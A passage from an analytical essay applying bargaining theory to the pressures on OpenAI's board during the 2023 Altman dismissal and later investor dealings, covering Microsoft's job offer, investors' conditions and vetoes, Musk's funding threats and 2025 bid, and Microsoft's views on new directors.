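Muthoo distinguishes an outside option from an inside option, which is what a party receives while the dispute goes on. A homeowner who enjoys living in a house, for example, is in less of a hurry to sell it. OpenAI's staff still had their salaries during the standoff, but the tender offer, which valued the company at $86 billion, was due to end in early December, and Fortune (2023) noted that the buyers had not yet wired the money. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* put the stakes of key employees at more than $10 million each. A long dispute would therefore have been expensive for them. In Muthoo's account, however, inside options stop mattering once one side has a sufficiently attractive outside option, so if Microsoft's offer was good enough, the staff did not need to outlast the board.

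### What makes a job offer firm

A company can announce in a sentence that it will hire several hundred people, but hiring them takes more. Five things make such an offer firm:

- **Written terms.** Employees need to know the position, the pay and the starting date, and to be able to prove what the company promised.
- **Matched equity.** People who would give up valuable shares need a specific replacement, including a schedule for when it vests.
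- **A legal vehicle.** Some company has to sign the contracts and issue the shares.
- **Offices and computing capacity.** AI researchers who cannot train models have a salary but not much of a job.
- **Board approval.** A chief executive may not have the authority to commit the sum that the offer requires.

American law only partly protects an employee who resigns before these are in place. Most jobs in the United States are at-will, which means either side can end them at any time, so even a new employer that honors its offer can usually dismiss the recruit soon afterwards. Courts can enforce some broken promises under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, which protects people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost by it. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan, Inc* (1981), the Supreme Court of Minnesota applied it to let a man recover damages after a company went back on its job offer.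 But many states refuse to apply the doctrine when someone quits for an at-will job that never materializes, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

California, where OpenAI is based, is more generous. An employer that breaks its promise of a job can owe the income that the employee lost by leaving the old one. Proskauer's *Toscano v. Greene Music, 124 Cal. App. 4th 685 (2004)* (2005) describes how Joseph Toscano resigned as general manager of a piano company to join Greene Music. Greene withdrew its offer two weeks before he was due to start. The trial judge awarded him $536,833, mostly for earnings he would have had up to his retirement in 2017. Greene appealed, arguing that such distant losses were speculative, and the appeal court reversed part of the judgment.

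Under this measure of damages, an employee who left OpenAI for Microsoft might have had little lost income to claim. If hundreds of colleagues had left at the same time, the old job and its shares might have been worth very little. A claim can also fail because the offer still needed approval. ABA Journal's *Judge reverses $77K jury verdict for police chief who quit job* describes a Minnesota police chief who resigned after another city made him an oral offer. A judge overturned the jury's award, partly because the chief knew that the city council still had to approve the offer and partly because he had not needed to resign so quickly.

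OpenAI's staff therefore had to rely mainly on Microsoft's reasons for keeping its word.

### What Microsoft had ready

Microsoft first prepared a new subsidiary. At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on the morning after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella texted him that he had "one idea", according to GeekWire. Less than 13 hours later, Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, describing the subsidiary, called Microsoft RAI Inc. after "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Altman replied "kk". The lawyers had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday.

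Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) says that Microsoft had already established the subsidiary by Saturday morning, but Smith's message is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and it describes a company that did not yet exist. The subsidiary had no money yet either, since Smith wrote that Microsoft could "then capitalize the subsidiary". Registering a company costs almost nothing, and a company that was bluffing could have done it just as fast with good lawyers. The preparation did remove one cause of delay, which mattered in a dispute that lasted five days.

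Buying out employees' equity was the expensive part of hiring OpenAI's staff. GeekWire reports that Nadella confirmed in his deposition an estimate of roughly $25 billion for taking in the team. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, traces the figures to a text message in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of buying out the staff's stakes at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. At $25 billion, the average for 770 employees is about $32 million each, though a few people held far more and most held less.

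Two things make the estimate less reliable. Lightcap was a senior OpenAI employee, one of the people Microsoft would have been paying, so he had no reason to choose a low number. It is also unclear what the money would have covered. GeekWire describes it as enough to match pay and unvested equity, which employees forfeit when they leave, but the higher figure in Lightcap's message included vested shares, which they normally keep. Buying vested shares would have protected employees against OpenAI's collapse, which is a much more generous promise and one that an employee would want in a contract.

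Microsoft instead addressed the staff through public statements. In a message quoted by SemiAnalysis, Nadella welcomed Altman as chief executive of the new group and said that Microsoft had learned to let founders keep "independent identities and cultures", citing GitHub, Mojang Studios and LinkedIn, which it had bought. This responded to one of the staff's main worries, that Microsoft was large and slow. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in a public post that OpenAI's staff had a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation". That wording did not specify how Microsoft would replace their equity, and GeekWire's detailed account of the exhibits mentions no signed employment contracts and no share plan for the new subsidiary.

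It mentions no approval by Microsoft's directors either. Smith had sent them a memo about the company's investment in OpenAI in January 2023, when Microsoft was adding $10 billion. They would presumably have expected to consider a commitment two and a half times as large. Microsoft could have spread the cost over several years by paying in its own shares, but someone would still have had to authorize the shares.

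Microsoft was strongest on computing. It had already built supercomputers for OpenAI and held a license to OpenAI's technology, so researchers who moved might have been able to keep working with models they knew. But GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. Microsoft would probably have had to take machines for the new group from its own teams or from what remained of OpenAI, which had a contract to use them.

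By Monday, Microsoft had computers, a named leader, and a company it could register within hours. It had an estimate of the cost but no signed commitment to pay it. Some observers still treated the move as finished. SemiAnalysis wrote that the new organization "will get hundreds of technical staff from OpenAI".

### Making an offer and hoping nobody accepts

Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. An offer can be credible even if the company would rather not fulfill it. Governments insure bank deposits hoping never to have to pay, and depositors believe them because refusing to pay would leave the government worse off than paying.

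Suppose Microsoft valued Altman's return to a working OpenAI at 10, hiring the staff itself at 5, and losing them to rivals at 0. It would have preferred the board to give way. But if the board refused and the staff resigned, Microsoft would have had to choose between 5 and 0, so it would have hired them. The same backward reasoning shows whether a threat is credible.

The same payoffs show why it is hard to infer Microsoft's motives from the offer. Suppose that without an offer there was a 30% chance that the board would take Altman back, and that the staff would otherwise have gone to rivals. Microsoft's average payoff would have been 3. An offer that had no effect on the board would have raised it to 6.5, because Microsoft would have hired the staff in the other 70% of cases. An offer that also raised the chance of Altman's return to 60% would have raised the payoff to 8. Microsoft would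 therefore have made the offer whether it only wanted insurance or wanted to put pressure on the board.

Nadella's trial testimony supports the insurance motive. He was worried that employees would leave en masse after Brockman did. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or going to Google or to xAI, Musk's AI company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. In Luciano-Adams' *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026), he also says he did not want recruiters to pick off the employees and wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees".

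The last of these claims is hard to accept as it stands. When a company's largest investor offers all its employees another job, the board doesn't gain control of them unless it wins them back by doing what they ask. The directors also thought Nadella had a preference. McCauley recalled that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to the CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. Both may be right, since he could have made his wishes clear without making a demand. Musk was suing Microsoft too, so Nadella had good reason to present the offer as a defensive move rather than as pressure on the board.

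His claim that he preferred not to hire the staff is easier to believe. Hiring them would have cost Microsoft about twice the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, and could have destroyed much of the value of that investment. Smith's January 2023 memo had projected a return of $92 billion on it. Microsoft also spent the Tuesday helping Altman choose a new board for OpenAI, which it would have had little reason to do if it had mainly wanted the staff.

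Microsoft had a stronger incentive to hire OpenAI's best researchers than the rest of its staff. Suppose the whole staff would have been worth $40 billion to Microsoft and cost $25 billion, while the 150 most valuable people would have been worth $32 billion and cost $15 billion. Once everyone had resigned, Microsoft would have gained $15 billion by keeping its promise to all of them and $17 billion by hiring only the 150. A blanket offer is therefore less credible to an ordinary employee than to a famous one. Hiring everyone would still have been the better choice if Altman and the senior researchers had refused to come without their colleagues, or if breaking the promise had done more than $2 billion of damage to Microsoft's reputation as an employer.

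### How the offer strengthened the staff's threat

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together. Luciano-Adams reports that she also said this gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back, and that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

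The coordination game described earlier suggests how an unsigned offer could have had such an effect. In that example, an offer that raises the value of leaving from 2 to 4 cuts the tipping share from 60% of colleagues to 20%. Employees who doubt the offer will value it at less than 4, but a walkout becomes the likely outcome once leaving is worth more than 2.5 to them. An employee whom Microsoft let down might still have the original option, worth 2. In that case, a chance of just over one in four that Microsoft would keep its word is enough.

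The offer was also public and open to everyone, so each employee knew that the others had it. That may have mattered even to people who never intended to work at Microsoft. Someone who hoped to join a startup could resign more safely with a Microsoft job to fall back on, and could expect hesitant colleagues to reason the same way. The staff's reluctance to join Microsoft, which several of them later admitted, is therefore compatible with Toner's testimony.

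Toner knows her own reasoning best, but she was describing it more than two years later. A director who lost might also find it easier to blame Microsoft's intervention than her own board's failure to persuade the staff. The order of events partly supports her account. The directors stood by their decision on the Sunday, before Nadella's announcement, and gave way within two days of it. The staff's letter arrived in the same two days, so its effect can't be separated from the offer's. But the letter cited Microsoft's assurance of jobs, so the offer probably influenced the board partly through the letter.

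Sutskever explained his change of sides more simply, saying he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He told the court that his reversal was "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. The exhibits complicate this explanation by showing that, unlike the three independent directors, he had a very large financial interest in the outcome. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that text messages between Lightcap, Altman and Nadella revealed that his vested equity was worth $4 billion. The difference between Lightcap's two estimates was whether Microsoft would pay for that equity. Sutskever stood to lose a fortune if OpenAI collapsed, and he could not count on Microsoft to replace it. But he had already risked that fortune by voting to dismiss Altman.

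### Rival offers and later group hires

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, competed with Microsoft for OpenAI's staff. He publicly offered to match any employee's pay and asked them to send their CVs directly to him. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, mentions this offer but credits Microsoft's blanket job guarantee with forcing the board to act.

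As commitments, the two offers were about equally firm, since both were public promises without contracts, but Microsoft's was worth more to an employee who expected colleagues to leave too. Benioff invited individuals to apply to a company that did not have Altman, a license to OpenAI's models or the machines that trained them. An employee who accepted would have lost the old team. Microsoft offered to keep the team together, so its offer became more attractive with each colleague who took it. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, similarly told Hetzner that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation if its people were most valuable together.

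Salesforce's offer may still have helped the staff. A rival bid can improve the terms of a deal without anyone accepting it, as in the example of the two companies that value a team at 100 and 70. Because Benioff promised to match pay in full, Microsoft would have found it harder to offer less. His offer also showed, on a small scale, how the staff could scatter among competitors, which Nadella said he feared.

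A later deal suggests that Microsoft could have absorbed a whole team, at least a small one whose employer cooperated. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI startup Inflection, along with most of the staff, and paid Inflection to license its models. Inflection was far smaller than OpenAI and agreed to the deal. In November 2023 Microsoft would have been hiring against the wishes of OpenAI's board, which might have gone to court over trade secrets or the use of its computers.

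Other employers have recruited selectively. When Meta built a new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025, it negotiated individually with researchers from OpenAI and other developers and offered some of them enormous sums. Several left OpenAI, but the company kept operating. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz from Thinking Machines Lab, the startup they had founded with Murati. An employer that wants only a few people can settle their terms privately, which makes the offers firmer and harder for the old company to counter. But private offers give the staff as a whole no leverage, because the board does not know about them and colleagues who have not received one cannot count on getting one.

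## Ultimatums from investors and donors

Microsoft's job offer put pressure on OpenAI's directors through their staff. Investors and donors can also press a board directly, by threatening to withhold money, refuse consent to its plans or sue. A board can judge such a threat as it would a threat to resign, by asking whether the investor or donor would be better off carrying it out if the board rejected the demand.

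### When withholding money is a credible threat

Suppose an investor planned to put 2 into a company, and now says it won't unless the board reverses a decision. If the board refuses, the investor saves 2 by withholding the money, but the company is left short of cash. The investor's stake, including the shares the 2 would have bought, is then worth less. If the stake is worth 5 less, withholding leaves the investor 3 worse off, and the threat is a bluff. If it is worth 1 less, the investor comes out 1 ahead, and the threat is credible.

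How much an investor loses by carrying out a threat depends partly on how much it already owns. In August 2017, when Microsoft had no stake in OpenAI, Altman asked it for a huge amount of computing at a low price. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, replied internally that he would not "take a complete bath" on the deal, according to court documents reported by GeekWire. Microsoft refused, and OpenAI used Google's computers instead. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and built products on its models, so cutting off OpenAI's computing would have damaged Microsoft too.

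The Google deal also shows why the board should ask who else could provide the money. If another investor will, the first can withhold its money without reducing the value of its stake, but the company loses nothing either. An investor has the most leverage when it owns little of the company and the company has no other source of funding.

A board's refusal to give in can turn an investor's bluff into a credible threat. If the refusal leads most of the staff to leave, investing another 2 may do little to rescue the company, so the investor's loss from withholding the money might shrink from 5 to 1.

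Some investors will carry out a threat at a loss to protect their reputation. Withholding funds might leave a venture capital firm 3 worse off than backing down. But if backing down would also lose it 4 in later negotiations with other companies, withholding would leave it 1 better off. However, founders may avoid a firm known for abandoning companies in trouble.

Giving in to an ultimatum helps the board only if the investor or donor would then pay. Suppose a donation costs 2, and the donor values its effect at 3 if the board agrees to a demand and at 1 if it doesn't. The donor pays only if the board agrees. A donor who has lost faith in the organization and values the effect at 1 either way won't pay even if the board agrees, so the board would gain nothing by agreeing.

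### Musk's ultimatum to OpenAI's founders

Musk was a donor to OpenAI and owned no shares in it, so he could stop giving without reducing the value of anything he owned. In the summer of 2017, he and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for its computing. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI was fighting his lawsuit when it published this account, but the emails it reproduced support part of it. In one, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly and said he would accept 25% of the influence on a larger board.

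On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the full range of human abilities). Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was close to its goal. They therefore expected their leverage to shrink over time, while Musk's formal control might last.

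Musk replied that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay". In a second email he added that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", which was no longer on offer. He had dropped his demand for control but still made his funding conditional on their commitment to stay.

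Musk's threat was credible because a donation was worth less to him if the team might leave, so a refusal would have given him a reason to stop paying. Without a commitment, he wrote, he would be a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". According to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman testified that the suspension left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". However, Brockman testified that Musk kept paying until 2020 for the office OpenAI shared with Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, AIChief reported. When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk would have had to pay for the space anyway, Musk replied, "I would have sublet it!", according to The Ringer.

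Musk warned OpenAI again in January 2018, saying he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and publicly distance himself unless it fixed its problems. He also proposed making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, but the team did not want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February.

Musk had carried out his threats without getting what he wanted. Brockman and Sutskever stayed at the nonprofit but, according to Brockman, did not commit to Musk's vision. OpenAI survived partly because others gave money. It missed its 2018 target of $100 million but raised almost $50 million from donors including the game developer Gabe Newell and a foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to an OpenAI blog post cited by Fortune (2024). Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019.

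The founders also had reason to doubt how much Musk would give if they complied, and such doubt weakens a threat to withhold money. He had urged them at the start to announce a $1 billion fund and had suggested that he could supply a billion himself, but he testified that he gave only $38 million because he "lost confidence in the team".

### Why investors pay in stages

An investor who pays everything at the start has nothing left to withhold. Paying in stages preserves the threat to stop paying, but that threat can become less credible with each payment. Suppose a project needs three payments of 2 and produces nothing until the investor has made all of them. The finished project would be worth 10 to the investor if the board accepts a demand, and 5 if it refuses.

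| Payments made before the refusal | Still to pay | Investor's gain from continuing | Threat to stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −1 | Credible |
| One | 4 | 1 | Bluff |
| Two | 2 | 3 | Bluff |

After the first payment, the investor would rather finish the project than abandon it, even if the board then refuses. The board therefore does best to wait for the first payment before refusing. The investor can prevent this by making each payment buy something useful on its own. If each payment of 2 bought something worth 1.7 after a refusal, the investor would do better to stop whenever the board refused.

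AI developers have needed much more money in each round than in the last, which also gives investors leverage. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Before the 2023 deal, it could have withheld over three times as much as it had already promised.

OpenAI's managers tried to please Microsoft without waiting for a threat. During the 2021 negotiations, GeekWire reports, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Murati's notes from 2022 listed $100 million in revenue as the company's most-cited goal, and she testified that Altman told her this was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. Altman also told employees that Nadella and Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said OpenAI needed to hit the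 target to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort and its business with other companies.

This is good evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed, but weaker evidence that Microsoft would have refused to pay. Altman relayed the condition, and a chief executive who wants employees to work toward a revenue target has a reason to make an investor sound strict. ChatGPT's success also changed the decision before Microsoft invested, so nobody learned what Microsoft would have done if OpenAI had missed the target.

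The condition changed the company's priorities without anyone overruling the board. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the gradual loss of a social mission to market pressure "amoral drift", and the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies the term to OpenAI. A board may find such a condition harder to resist than an ultimatum, because managers can adopt the target as their own before the directors have anything to refuse.

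### SoftBank's $20 billion condition

An investor can also write the condition into a contract. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement of 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and its partners would pay $10 billion in April. In December they would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had restructured its for-profit arm by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. If it had not, the second payment would be $10 billion.

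The contract made the smaller payment the default, so SoftBank did not have to convince anyone that it would make a painful choice later. OpenAI would have had to persuade SoftBank to pay more than it owed. The contract also limited the threat, because SoftBank had to pay the second $10 billion whatever happened.

But companies can renegotiate a contract when both sides prefer to, so the credibility test still matters. Because partners were to provide part of the larger sum, a missed deadline would have saved SoftBank itself about $12.5 billion. It had paid about $9.7 billion for its existing stake, so at that price it would have saved more than it could lose on those shares. However, the agreement also let it buy new shares at the March valuation, and in October 2025 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion. If OpenAI had missed the deadline but still been worth close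 to that, SoftBank would have wanted to buy the new shares anyway.

SoftBank's threat was never tested, because OpenAI restructured in October 2025. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that the company made its final payment on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%. The investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 had a harsher condition, because they could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure in time. A right to a refund can be more alarming than a threat to withhold funding, because the company may already have spent the money.

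These conditions were not the only cause of the restructuring, since OpenAI's managers wanted it too. The conditions mattered more to the directors and public officials who had to approve it, because the managers had raised the cost of rejecting it by accepting the investors' terms.

Investors do not always stage payments as a threat. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in payments of $10 billion on fixed dates, subject to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It borrowed $10 billion to make the July payment (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026), so the schedule may have had more to do with SoftBank's finances than with control over OpenAI. An investor that has promised to pay on a fixed date, with no condition about the board's conduct, can do little to pressure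 the board by threatening to withhold the money.

### Microsoft's veto

An investor with a contractual veto can block a change without withholding anything. Its threat to do so is credible if it prefers the present arrangement to the proposed one. Suppose the present arrangement is worth 6 to the investor and a restructuring would be worth 4. The investor will veto it. But if the company would gain 10 from the restructuring, it can offer the investor 3 of that, and both will be better off.

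In 2025, Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had approval rights over major decisions. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that these rights covered OpenAI's plan to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

SoftBank's condition made Microsoft's consent more valuable to OpenAI. If Microsoft had refused, OpenAI would have lost $20 billion of expected investment as well as the benefits of the new structure. An investor with a veto can gain bargaining power from another investor's deadline even if the two never speak.

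In September 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle the terms. Microsoft received a 27% stake and a promise from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. It is unclear how much of this Microsoft owed to the veto. It had put billions into OpenAI and supplied much of its computing, so it would have expected a large stake even without the veto.

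The veto had been far less useful in November 2023 because it did not cover the choice of a chief executive. Microsoft and the other investors had to look for other ways to hurt the board, or at least to make it think they would.

### Threats to sell or to campaign

Shareholders in a public company can threaten to sell. In 2009 Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer modeled a large shareholder who knows more than other investors about whether a manager is harming the company. Such a shareholder wants to sell before everyone else finds out, so the threat is credible even if the shareholder doesn't want to punish the manager. Other investors take the sale as bad news and the share price falls, which hurts a manager whose pay depends on the share price. Admati and Pfleiderer found that the threat often makes managers behave better, but its effect depends on whether they are tempted to do something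 harmful or to avoid doing something useful.

In Doron Levit's 2019 model, an investor talks privately with a board. The investor's advice is cheap talk, but if the board ignores it, the investor can sell its shares or start a public campaign. The board may therefore have reason to listen even if the investor never mentions either option.

A large stake makes an investor's threat to campaign more credible, but it makes a threat to withhold money less credible. Suppose a campaign costs 1 and has a 30% chance of success. An investor whose stake would rise by 5 if the campaign succeeded gains 1.5 on average, which is more than the cost, so they will campaign. An investor with a fifth of that stake gains only 0.3 on average, so they won't.

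Investors' threats to sell had little direct force against OpenAI's board. The shares had no public market, and the independent directors owned none. Investors could not campaign for a shareholder vote on the board either, because only the directors chose its members. But the staff owned shares and were waiting for investors to buy some of them.

### Thrive Capital and the employees' share sale

Thrive Capital had invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI earlier in 2023, and that autumn it was leading a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, according to *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023). The Information reported that the buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. If OpenAI's 770 employees had sold equal amounts of stock totaling $1 billion, each would have received about $1.3 million.

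The buyers had good reason to withdraw if Altman did not return. A tender offer pays employees rather than the company, so canceling it would not have left OpenAI short of cash or directly reduced the value of Thrive's existing stake. But if the shares had lost half their value, buyers who completed a $1 billion purchase would have lost $500 million at once.

Employees did not need a threat to see that the share sale was at risk. By the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. That night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. It went ahead after the reinstatement but did not close until February 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gives the original valuation of $86 billion, while other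 reports put it at $80 billion. Either figure fits the view that the buyers were mainly worried about losing Altman and his team.

In public accounts, Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, does not sound like someone issuing an ultimatum. Beltran recounts that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called Kushner first after the dismissal, expecting him to be panicked, but Kushner asked, "What can I do to help?" The anecdote comes from an executive on good terms with Kushner, but it is plausible. Kushner could be kind to OpenAI's managers and still refuse to buy the shares.

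Game theorists distinguish a threat from a warning, which tells the listener what the speaker would do anyway. Thrive didn't need to threaten to cancel the sale to get its way, because a buyer would obviously be foolish to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company that might lose most of its researchers. The board couldn't change that by standing firm, as it might against a bluff. It could only have tried to show that OpenAI would still be worth close to that price without Altman.

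### Cloud credits and threats to sue

*More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman* (2023) quotes a Forbes report that some investors were considering a plan to make the board's position "untenable" through a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit, and Microsoft's withholding of cloud computing credits.

Withholding the credits would have stopped much of OpenAI's work, but the threat was not very credible while the staff remained. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models and used them in its own products, so it would have damaged its own business as well as its investment. It might also have broken its contract. Shontell noted that Microsoft could still owe OpenAI billions of dollars under existing obligations. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the company would have had much less to protect, so a staff revolt would have made the threat more credible.

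Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that on the Monday some venture capital firms were still exploring a suit against the board, and that one person familiar with the matter expected several firms to contribute. It was unclear what they would accuse the directors of.

Investors can make a threat to sue more credible by splitting the legal costs. Suppose a suit costs 3 and has an expected benefit of 4, shared equally among three investors. An investor who sued alone would pay 3 and receive 1.33 on average, so no one would sue. If all three split the cost, each would pay 1 for the same expected benefit. Investors who believed that their shares might become worthless also had little to lose by suing their own company's board.

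But the legal case looked weak. The venture firms had, in Mathews' words, "no actual control", and had been warned in their contracts to expect little protection. OpenAI had told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said it had no obligation to make a profit, according to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*. The investors had also accepted an agreement, quoted by Lawfare, that put the mission before profit, and Fried and Reiter found no fiduciary duty that protected them from the directors.

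A court would also have been very unlikely to decide such a case in five days. The threat may have had force mainly because a lawsuit could be expensive and embarrassing for individual directors, who owned no shares but would have had to answer the allegations. None of the investors is known to have sued, and they no longer had a reason to once the directors gave in.

Musk's later suit shows that a plaintiff can cause a lot of trouble even when many lawyers would expect him to lose. ProMarket (2024) called Musk "surely the wrong person" to bring his claim, because donors lack standing. Yet the judge refused OpenAI's request to end the case before trial, according to the court order on FindLaw. Fortune reported that Musk asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He lost, but only after OpenAI had gone through a trial and its executives'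 private messages had become public. A rich litigant with a weak case can therefore make a credible threat if he values those effects more than his legal fees.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, while the suit was under way, Musk and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI's operating assets. The group included the investment firms 8VC, Vy Capital and Valor Equity Partners. In a four-page letter, they offered $97.375 billion in cash, set a deadline of 10 May and asked for access to OpenAI's facilities, books and records (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*).

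Altman rejected the bid the same day in a social media post. The board later rejected it unanimously, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that "OpenAI is not for sale", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "sham bid". It alleged that someone had leaked the bid to the media before it reached the board, according to a Reuters story carried by WIFC.

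In August a judge allowed the counterclaims to proceed. They accused Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with OpenAI's business (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that the bid was a sham.

A written price, named investors and a deadline make an offer look serious, but they are easy to produce, and a letter of intent usually does not oblige anyone to buy. The deadline put little pressure on the board, since by missing it the board would lose only an offer it did not want. The request for the books is ambiguous, because a genuine buyer would need to inspect them, but Musk also owned a competitor that could learn from them.

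Musk might well have paid if the board had accepted, because the price may have been a bargain. Seven weeks later, SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $260 billion. That valuation and Musk's bid are not strictly comparable, because the bid was for assets under the nonprofit's control and OpenAI's investors had their own claims on its profits. But Musk also had good reason to expect a refusal, so he could have made an offer he was unable to finance at little risk.

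Musk could benefit even if the board refused or ignored his bid, because it could still complicate OpenAI's conversion. The nonprofit planned to give up some of its rights over the business in exchange for a stake in it, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder for the directors to justify accepting much less. Two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI halted the conversion, which made the bid something like an ultimatum.

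The known facts therefore fit both a genuine offer and a tactic, and Musk may have been happy with either result. He could have made the offer more convincing by depositing several billion dollars that OpenAI would keep if the board accepted and his group then failed to pay. A bidder without the money would be reluctant to do this, but one ready to complete the purchase would expect to lose nothing.

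### Microsoft's say over OpenAI's new directors

The clearest evidence of what investors gained from their leverage in November 2023 comes from the text messages about OpenAI's new board. A less redacted version, released when Nadella testified in May 2026, showed many of the rejected candidates' names. GeekWire describes the exchange on 21 November, in which Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, for their opinions while he negotiated his return. These are some of the people they discussed:

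| Candidate | Response from Microsoft's executives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott gave a "strong, strong no", and Nadella objected | Did not join |
| William "Bing" Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, but Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great", and Nadella liked the message | Did not join |
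| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined later |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky" | Joined immediately |

Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussions. The board was formally free to ignore them, but Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had without formal control. GeekWire called this influence "something closer to a shadow veto".

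Summers's appointment suggests that Microsoft had influence but no veto. After Smith objected, Altman said that he would accept Summers to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Summers joined the board. Microsoft wanted Altman back and OpenAI intact, so wrecking the agreement over one director would have left it worse off. Altman could reasonably treat its objection as a preference rather than a threat.

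Microsoft may have had more influence on matters the other parties cared less about. Altman could drop Greene without endangering his return, and he had a reason to keep his largest investor happy. Greene might not have joined even with Microsoft's approval, since Johnson did not join despite Microsoft's praise. Still, Altman would not have asked an ordinary outsider about either of them. Microsoft's money, computers and open job offer to the staff gave him a reason to ask, even if Nadella never threatened to use them.

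Nadella acknowledged objecting to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

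## Calculating when a board should hold and when it should yield

When hundreds of employees threaten to resign, a board has to answer before it can find out whether they mean it. OpenAI's directors gave in without learning how many signers of the November 2023 letter would have left. A board can still choose sensibly if it judges how likely a mass departure must be for giving in to be the better choice. That threshold depends on how much the board values each outcome.

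### The threshold for giving in

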